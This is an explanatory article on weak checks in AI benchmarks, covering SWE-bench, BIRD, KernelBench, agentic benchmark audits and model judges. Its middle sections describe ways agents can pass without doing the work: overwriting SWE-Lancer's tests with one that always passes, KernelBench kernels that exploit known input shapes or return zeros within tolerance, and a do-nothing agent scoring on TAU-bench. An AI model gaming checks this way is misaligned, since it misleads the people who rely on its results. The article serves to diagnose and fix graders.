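- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks a program that draws diagrams of code to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails.
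- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The developers of SymPy had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

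Overly strict tests can also favour a model that has seen the answer in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django release that introduced it. All the models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

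Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now of historical interest. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own results on the benchmark. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' scores. The patches in the two 2025 studies are even older, from when the best agents solved 55% to 62% of the tasks. The error rates in those studies show how weak the tests were but don't describe current agents.

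OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers identified tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

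### Two queries that agree by accident

A text-to-SQL benchmark gives a model a question in English and expects a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. BIRD, one such benchmark, has 1,533 development questions about 11 databases, and each question has a reference query. The grader runs both the model's query and the reference query on the same test database and passes the model if they return the same set of rows. This compares the two outputs in full, but for only one input, because a query's input is the whole database.

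Suppose the question is how many orders each customer has placed, and the database has these two tables:

| Customer ID | Name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ada |
| 2 | Ben |

| Order ID | Customer ID |
|---|---|
| 101 | 1 |
| 102 | 1 |
| 103 | 2 |

A correct query is:

```
SELECT c.name, COUNT(o.id)
FROM customers c LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
```

The model writes the same query with JOIN instead of LEFT JOIN. A LEFT JOIN keeps customers who have no orders, while a plain JOIN drops them. On this database both queries return Ada with 2 and Ben with 1, so the wrong query passes. If the database also had a customer Cleo with no orders, the correct query would return a third row, Cleo with 0, which the wrong query would omit.

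The error shows up only when a customer has no orders. A database with one customer and no orders is therefore enough to expose it, and adding a million rows wouldn't help if every customer in them had an order. Running both queries on several varied databases can help, but it catches the error only if one of them includes a customer without orders. Searching for a database on which the two queries differ is more reliable.

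*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically. It starts with tables of at most one row, whose values are unknown, and translates both queries into logical formulas about those values. A solver then looks for values that make the queries' results differ. If one query selects IDs above 1 and the other selects IDs above 2, the solver finds a table containing only the ID 2. If the solver finds no difference, *SpotIt* allows one more row per table, up to five. When the solver does find a difference, *SpotIt* runs both queries on the resulting database to confirm it.

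The researchers applied the search to queries that BIRD's grader had accepted from ten methods. Accuracy fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 percentage points. The methods ranked first to fourth on the test database changed places:

| Method | Accuracy on the test database | Accuracy after the search |
|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% (1st) | 58.8% (3rd) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.8% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.9% (6th) |
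| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4th) | 59.5% (2nd) |

Klopfenstein and colleagues also collected every database on which some method's query returned a different result from the reference query, and tested all the other methods' queries on them. This lowered accuracy by up to one more point and moved CSC-SQL to fourth. A benchmark can reuse these databases as a test suite without running the solver again.

The lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because the search shows only that two queries differ. The researchers examined a random sample of 50 differences for CSC-SQL and found that the main problem was the model's query in 26% of them, an ambiguous question in 10% and the reference query in the rest. If the sample is typical, only about three of the 12.5 points that CSC-SQL lost reflect errors in its queries.

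One reference query was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. It should have excluded results marked "-" and "+-", but because of a misused OR it excluded only "-". On the test database, it still returned the same date of birth as a correct query. On 36 questions, all ten methods produced an accepted query that differed from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the methods were wrong in two.

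The search can miss differences that appear only in larger databases. Suppose a question asks for customers with at least ten orders, and the model's query finds those with more than ten. The two queries return the same result on every database with five rows per table. Raising the row limit would reveal this difference, but no program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always agree. In practice, most of the differences appeared early, and Klopfenstein and colleagues gained little by allowing more than three rows.

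### What five random inputs leave fixed in GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 250 computations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asks for faster versions. The grader compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs, which have the same array dimensions and numerical precision and differ only in their values.

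More random inputs of this kind would add little. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 kernels with five random inputs and with 100, and each kernel either passed on every input or failed on every input. A single input may contain millions of random values, and another million from the same range test much the same behaviour. Which errors the tests miss depends on what the inputs have in common.

A kernel's errors can depend on the shape of its input. Kernels often read a row of numbers in blocks of fixed size and fill the unused places in the last block. Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. The programmer should fill the unused places with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. If the programmer uses 0 instead, each filled place adds 1 to the sum. For the row (0, 0, 0) in a block of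 four, the faulty kernel returns shares of 1/4 instead of 1/3. The error doesn't appear with a row of 256 numbers, because the row fills its blocks exactly.

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted this error in a kernel. The kernel passed on all ten regular shapes but failed on six of ten shapes chosen to fall at or near block edges. Sarkar's wider test, with varied shapes and tighter tolerances, caught all nine faulty kernels in the main set and passed all 15 correct ones. Because Sarkar wrote the faults, these results show which errors a fixed shape can hide but don't measure how often models make them.

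**Tolerance.** A correct kernel may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch and round them differently, so the grader has to accept small deviations. KernelBench accepts an output value x if

|x − y| ≤ a + r·|y|,

where y is PyTorch's value. At the lower precision that many kernels use, a and r are both 0.01. One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The shares in a row average 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the allowed deviation. A kernel that returns only zeros passes.

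*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of zeros passes four of the first 60 problems. Two kernels in the researchers' own experiments had benefited from this. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers considered this kernel their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than PyTorch, which is physically impossible for this operation.

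They propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output and testing properties that the result must have, such as rows that add up to 1. Either check would have caught both kernels. Simply tightening the tolerance can cause correct runs to be rejected. In a separate experiment by Sarkar, cited in Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), tolerances fitted to each operation raised detection of faulty runs from 73% to 82% but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs.

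ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, turns every negative number into 0, so a ReLU kernel that always returns 0 would pass a test with only negative inputs. Ordinary random test inputs leave out very large values, infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the marker for undefined results such as 0/0.

Shah and Shrestha tested such inputs, along with other shapes and precisions, on 2,638 kernels that a public system had accepted, and found at least one fault in 62.1% of them. In 39.5%, they found a fault using a check that involves no numerical tolerance, such as the kernel giving different results on repeated runs or returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN.

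Most of the 39.5% comes from the check on NaN and infinity. Without that check, the figure falls to 8.7%, while the 62.1% falls less, to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement must behave exactly like the original, and a kernel that hides a NaN can conceal a failure earlier in a calculation. But a user who never has such values would not be affected.

The researchers also ran a copy of KernelBench's check on the same kernels. It passed 1,487 that their own checks rejected and failed only 14 that theirs accepted. They then traced 31 of the disputed kernels by hand, choosing cases from every type of fault rather than in proportion to how common each type was. They judged 16 broken outright and 8 faulty only under a tighter tolerance, while the other 7 fell outside the scope of the audit. Because of how the cases were chosen, these shares can't be applied to all 1,487.

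KernelBench also shows the model the code that generates the inputs, which reveals their exact shapes and range of values. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes kernels that exploited this, for example by taking a shortcut in a normalisation step that works only for the known inputs. After the researchers withheld these details, no model produced such a kernel. They also decided that two of the six kernels their model judges had flagged were legitimate. These two were specialised for one shape, as a human engineer's might be, but the judges had required them to work for any input.

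KernelBench's first scores are also out of date. In February 2025, the best models wrote correct kernels that ran faster than PyTorch's on fewer than 20% of tasks overall. By September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation problems and had confirmed a speed-up on 22 of the 56.

### Other errors measured in benchmark checks

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for tasks, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found weaknesses in the grading of seven. For KernelBench, they retested a published set of kernels and found that the benchmark's check had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points because it never varied the shapes or memory layouts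 of the test inputs.

They also measured these errors:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task that is impossible by design | 38 points too high |
| WebArena | The check ignores extra text in an answer and accepts empty replies to some questions | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | An agent can overwrite the tests with one that always passes | Up to 100% without solving a task |
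| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The check looks for a certain command in a log, even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, and the checks no longer find the right parts of the page | 28 points too low |

On TAU-bench's airline tasks, the agent that did nothing outscored one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of them. Most of these figures show how well a deliberately simple or dishonest agent could score, so they aren't estimates of how much honest agents gained. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures, however, come from real agents' work.

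Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers measure how much of the code their tests run, and vary the data types, memory layouts and value ranges of random inputs. They also recommend checking whether the inputs affect the output at all and, where a weakness remains, publishing an estimate of its effect on the scores.

### When a check can cover every input

Testing every input is practical only when there are few of them. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, and a function of one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion. At a billion tests per second, testing every 32-bit number takes about four seconds, but testing every pair of them takes 585 years. A tester could therefore check ReLU's arithmetic on every 16-bit number, but this would not show whether a kernel correctly divides arrays of every shape into blocks.

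Formal methods reason logically about many inputs at once instead of testing each one. SpotIt uses them to cover every database up to its row limit, provided it can translate both queries and the solver finishes in time. When it found a difference, it took less than four seconds on average, with a limit of ten minutes per search. Queries it can't handle keep their original pass. It could handle 94% to 97% of the accepted queries in BIRD, but only 51% to 61% in Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complex SQL.

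Formal checking also needs an exact statement of what is correct. A SQL query has a reference query, though the reference may be wrong, and a GPU kernel has a mathematical definition plus an allowed rounding error. A software patch usually has only a bug report in ordinary prose. A proof that a patch behaves exactly like the developers' fix would show that it is at least as good, but requiring one would reject every valid patch that differs in a detail the bug report doesn't specify.

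Stronger checks on patches take a lot of people's time, because someone has to decide what the issue report required. UTBoost's tests cost $1.60 per task in model calls and took 300 hours of computing to run in full, and two people still had to review the disagreements. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers.

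## Comparing everything with code, and leaving the rest to a model

A script can check every row of a table, though it can't test a program on every possible input. A limit on tool calls therefore doesn't by itself force a judge agent to sample a table. If the judge can run code, it can compare all 10,000 rows of the example table with a reference in one call, while reading both tables 40 rows at a time would take 500 calls.

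### A comparison in six steps

Here are four rows of a reference, next to the four rows that an agent delivered:

| Reference: company number | Reference: revenue (€) | Agent: company number | Agent: revenue (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00417 | 1,250,000 | 417 | 1.25m |
| 00982 | 84,000 | 982 | 84000 |
| 01336 | 3,300,000 | 982 | 84000 |
| 02050 | 610,000 | 2050 | 601000 |

The agent listed company 982 twice, left out 1336 and swapped two digits in the last revenue figure. A script can find all three errors in six steps:

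| Step | Error it catches | Mistake that would spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the rows of both tables | Lost or surplus rows | Counting a header as a row, or reading only the first sheet |
| 2. Convert keys and values to one format | None, but it prevents false differences | Converting so much that different values become equal |
| 3. Look for repeated keys | The same company listed twice | Deleting the repeats without reporting them |
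| 4. Match the keys in both directions | Missing rows and invented rows | Keeping only the rows that match |
| 5. Compare values within a tolerance | Wrong values | Setting the tolerance too wide, or letting empty cells pass |
| 6. List every difference | Errors that a single total would hide | Printing only the first few |

Step 1 finds no difference here because the tables' counts match, with one company repeated and another missing. Comparing counts can show that two tables differ, but not that they agree.

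Step 2 has to come before any matching because spreadsheet programs often drop the zeros at the start of a number. Without conversion, none of the agent's keys would match the reference, and the script would report four missing companies and four invented rows. Conversion can also introduce errors. The date 03/04/2026 is in April in Britain and in March in the United States, and a German spreadsheet may write 1,250 as 1.250.

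Step 3 finds the second 982. It should run before the script joins the tables, because a join pairs every copy of a key in one table with every copy in the other, so two copies in each table become four rows.

Step 4 shows that 1336 is missing. A script that compares only the rows left after an ordinary join would miss this, because the join drops 1336, as it dropped the customer without orders in the SQL example.

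In step 5, the swapped digits change the revenue by 1.5%, so a tolerance of 2% would accept them. A figure that the agent only had to copy needs no tolerance beyond rounding. A script that flags a row when |x − y| > t will also miss empty cells, because pandas, a Python library for working with tables, reads an empty numerical cell as NaN, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The script should instead accept a row only when |x − y| ≤ t and flag the rest.

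For step 6, the script can save the full list of differences to a file and print the number of each kind. If it prints thousands of differences, the tool may cut the output short, and the judge will again see only a sample.

A judge that writes its own script can make any of these mistakes, and the script will usually still run without an error. To test the script, the judge can delete one row from a copy of the reference, duplicate another and change one value, then check that the script reports exactly those three differences.

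### From a list of differences to a verdict

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Scale AI, a company that makes training tasks for agents. Coding models had written 603 programmatic checks, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the deliverables of 38 tasks. None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted work.

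In 25 cases, the check missed the error and gave full marks. In the other 13, it caught the wrong number, but that number was one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Comparing more items would have helped only in the first 25 cases. For the other 13, the researchers recommend a hard gate, a rule that fails the whole document if a central fact is wrong.

A verdict can also be too strict. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In task 010, the agent has to go through emails, tell the real approval letter from several decoys and draw up a checklist that covers ten files. Shi and colleagues report that the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1, although the work has dozens of steps. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task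 and two weaker models scored 1. In task 018, which involves scheduling a meeting, the agent gets no marks if the time or format is slightly different.

The grader may have been right despite the reversed ranking, because a strong model can make a real mistake on one task. But an agent can score 0 for one wrong line or for doing no work at all, so the score is of little use to anyone trying to improve the agent.

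These two tasks aren't typical of the benchmark either. *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and reports two scores, one that gives partial credit and one that requires every checkpoint to pass. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% with partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts the stricter score. The benchmark's paper does confirm that task 010 requires an exact final state or format.

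As with WideSearch's tables, strict scoring makes errors in the checks more serious, because one wrong rejection fails a perfect run. Such rejections caused the false fails that Dong and colleagues found in WebArena and the original OSWorld.

### Finding the answer before comparing it

The six steps work only if the script can locate the values. In a long written answer, finding the right number can be harder than comparing it. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied this with 153 data-analysis questions that each have a single number as the answer. LAMBDA, a multi-agent system, answered them with a mixture of code, results, tables and suggestions for further work.

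The researchers graded the answers in three stages. First, a strict text rule chose the passage that best matched the question's keywords and collected the numbers in it. It accepted the answer if the closest of these numbers was within 2% of the reference. If the rule rejected an answer, GPT-4o-mini read the whole output, extracted the number LAMBDA presented as its answer and accepted it if it was within 3%. Finally, a person looked at snippets of up to 100 characters to find cases that needed attention, then labelled every task from the full transcript.

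By these labels, LAMBDA had answered 72 questions correctly:

| Grader | Correct answers recognised | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, using the last number in the output | 19 of 72 | 26% |
| Strict rule, using keywords to choose a passage | 62 of 72 | 86% |
| Lenient grader | 70 of 72 | 97% |

The lenient grader passed an answer if either the rule or the model accepted it, so the 97% is the recall of the two together. The model accepted eight of the ten correct answers that the better rule had rejected. None of these graders passed any of the 81 wrong answers, but by the rule of three the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 4%.

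For one question, LAMBDA had to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen loan belonged to someone who owned a home or had a mortgage. It got the right answer, 0.61, which appeared in both the program's output and the text. It also printed the first rows of a table with 55 columns. The strict rule selected the block of code as the best match for the question and extracted 2 as the answer from the instruction `round(probability, 2)`, where 2 is the number of decimal places. GPT-4o-mini extracted 0.61, and so did the same strict rule in another run where the output was arranged differently.

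The strict rule could also accept wrong answers. It picks the number closest to the reference, so it can credit a figure that the agent mentioned but didn't choose as its answer. The labels can't show whether the 3% tolerance was too wide, because the person who assigned them used the same tolerance. If the correct answer is 4.4, rounded to the nearest tenth, that tolerance would also accept 4.3 and 4.5.

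Most runs needed a follow-up message asking for only the number. With these messages, 149 of the 153 runs gave a number that could be graded, compared with 55 without them, and the lenient grader's recall rose from 35% to 97%. Part of this gain came from LAMBDA finishing its work. In one task, its first response had only displayed the data and asked which column to use. A benchmark can avoid much of the search for an answer by requiring agents to put it in a named file or field.

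The snippets were a partial check too. Judgements based on them alone agreed with the final labels on 136 of the 153 tasks (89%). Some snippets contained the agent's reasoning but cut off its answer.

Even a correct comparison may not settle whether an answer is acceptable. On one task, LAMBDA gave a p-value of 0.006, while the reference was 0.012, and both graders rejected the answer. LAMBDA had used a one-sided test, which counts extreme results in only one direction, while the reference value came from a two-sided test. The question didn't specify which to use, so someone has to decide whether the agent's choice was acceptable.

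### A judge with the answer in front of it

To avoid writing comparison code, a designer might give the reference to a model grader. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The benchmark has 3,808 instances, each with a user's request, a set of 8 to 19 tools and a reference sequence of two to five tool calls. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions. The hard version is vaguer, but the correct calls stay the same.

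Five models proposed tool calls, and six models judged them, with and without the reference. GPT-5.4 was in both groups. The judges scored four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1: the choice of tools, their arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. Code scored the same aspects by comparing the calls with the reference. For each aspect, the agreement between the two is

1 − |p − ℓ|,

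where p is the code's score and ℓ is the judge's.

On hard requests without the reference, Verma and colleagues report that agreement levelled off between 77% and 82%, whichever judge they used. The detailed results range more widely, from 69% to 85%, but they vary mainly with the model that proposed the calls. Averaged over the five proposing models, agreement was between 78% and 80% for each of the six judges.

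These figures are less impressive than they look. If a judge gives every call full marks, ℓ is always 1 and its agreement equals p, the code's average score for the calls. For Llama 3.3 70B's calls on hard requests, that average was 84.5%. The six judges' agreement on the same calls was 83.3% to 84.6%, about the same as a judge would get by giving every call full marks. Over all five models, such a judge would have reached about 75% agreement.

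The instructions contributed to this because they told judges without a reference to give full marks by default. Changing the default to 0.5 raised agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' calls, but by no more than one point for the other three.

Showing the reference to the judges had mixed effects. QwQ-32B's agreement rose from 76.6% to 84.1% on hard requests handled by Llama 3.1 8B, but average agreement fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

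In one case, a user asked for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, then a safe storage temperature, then the shelf life at that temperature. The reference had three calls, but the agent made only two. The code scored the agent's sequence 0.67. Gemini, with the reference in its prompt, gave it full marks because the two calls were in a logical order. Without the reference, Gemini gave it 0.5, but for a different fault. Counting the calls in both lists would have revealed the missing one.

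A further test replaced the reference with one from an unrelated request. Gemini's agreement on hard requests was 78.9% with either reference. The paper's main results give 82.2% for the right reference, so the wrong one may have lowered agreement by about three points. Either way, agreement would have fallen much further if Gemini had been comparing calls with the reference. Two unrelated requests seldom need the same tools, so it would have rejected nearly every call.

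A model judge given a reference list can read it alongside the agent's output and write a plausible verdict without comparing every item, and a single score doesn't show whether it compared them all. A full comparison labels each item as matched, missing, extra or different. If the judge has to record a result for every reference item, or run a script that does so, omissions become visible.

The code's comparison wasn't always right either. In a request about a suspicious payment, the agent had to calculate two separate measures and then combine them. It calculated the two in the opposite order from the reference, which doesn't affect the result, but the code scored the sequence 0.33, while QwQ-32B gave it full marks. In a check of 480 of the code's scores on hard requests, human annotators agreed with 92.7% overall but only 82.5% of the scores for arguments. Most of the disputed scores penalised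 extra arguments that the tool allowed. The annotators saw the code's scores before deciding, which may have raised agreement.

### Which questions go to code and which to a model

ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks, checks the end result of the agent's work, so the order of its steps doesn't matter. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent must add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. It is free to read the ticket first, skip an unnecessary look-up or retry a failed one.

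After the run, code computes a hash of the whole database and compares it with that of the expected database. Any wrong, missing or additional change makes the hashes differ, so this check also catches side effects that a checklist like OpenComputer's would miss. But a hash doesn't show where the databases differ, and it also changes if the agent words a free-text field differently.

The agent must also tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. There are many ways to say this, so a model answers one yes-or-no question about the reply. Microsoft's account gives no error rate for these answers, but in its analysis of failed runs, 8% failed because of the reply and 92% because of tool use or changes to the records.

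*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies' databases and documents, then asks agents 256 questions about them. Code alone grades the answers, while both code and a model check that the simulation is sound. *OSWorld 2.0* uses models for 11.53% of its total score, and for no more than half of any task's score.

| What is being checked | Questions for code | Questions for a model |
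|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox, the quiet-room task | Is the final database identical to the expected one? | Does the reply say that the preference is subject to availability? |
| SynthCorp, agents' answers | Does every reference row match a different row of the output? | None |
| SynthCorp, the simulation | Is a variable undefined, an output overwritten, a linked record missing, a write undeclared, a text value a placeholder, an event unscheduled or wrongly timed, a table unexpectedly empty, or has the database returned an error? | Does a program break a required relation between values, omit a required output or use a constant instead of a random draw? Does a result contradict its inputs? Does the calendar depart from the user's instructions? |
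| OSWorld 2.0 | Are the files and application records in the required state? | Does an edited image meet the visual requirements? Does an email suit its context? |

In SynthCorp's simulation checks, the model judges the requirements that are stated only in ordinary prose. The rest are formal conditions that code can test on every row, event or operation.

Shi and colleagues give a practical reason for grading with code wherever possible. Their model judge gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the code gave all three the same score. The judge also needs access to everything it grades. When its software extracted the text of a perfect financial memo but not the charts, the judge gave the memo only 0.5 and marked the items about the unseen charts as correct. Once a vision model had processed the charts, the judge gave the memo 0.98 and also caught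 an error in another memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain.

SynthCorp's rule for answers ignores row order, extra columns and small rounding differences. Each reference row must match a different output row. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rule catches missing rows, but they don't say whether extra rows count against an answer.

The rule is also still too strict about format. When agents worked directly with the files, 56% of Claude Opus 5.5's failed runs and 61% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's had the right numbers in a different form. Some gave names instead of ID numbers, while others lacked a column that the reference happened to include. Accepting these answers would raise Claude's score from 88.8% to 94% and DeepSeek's from 77.7% to 90%. Deciding whether a name is as good as an ID requires reading the question, so a model could review these mismatches after the code lists them.

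Splitting the grading between code and a model doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. One of SynthCorp's questions asked how many members of a loyalty scheme had Bronze status on 21 August. The reference answer was originally 880, based on a table that the simulated company had overwritten on 26 August. The simulation's log showed the overwrite, and the correct number was 826. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 of its runs and got everything else right, so a full comparison against the original reference would have passed all 12.
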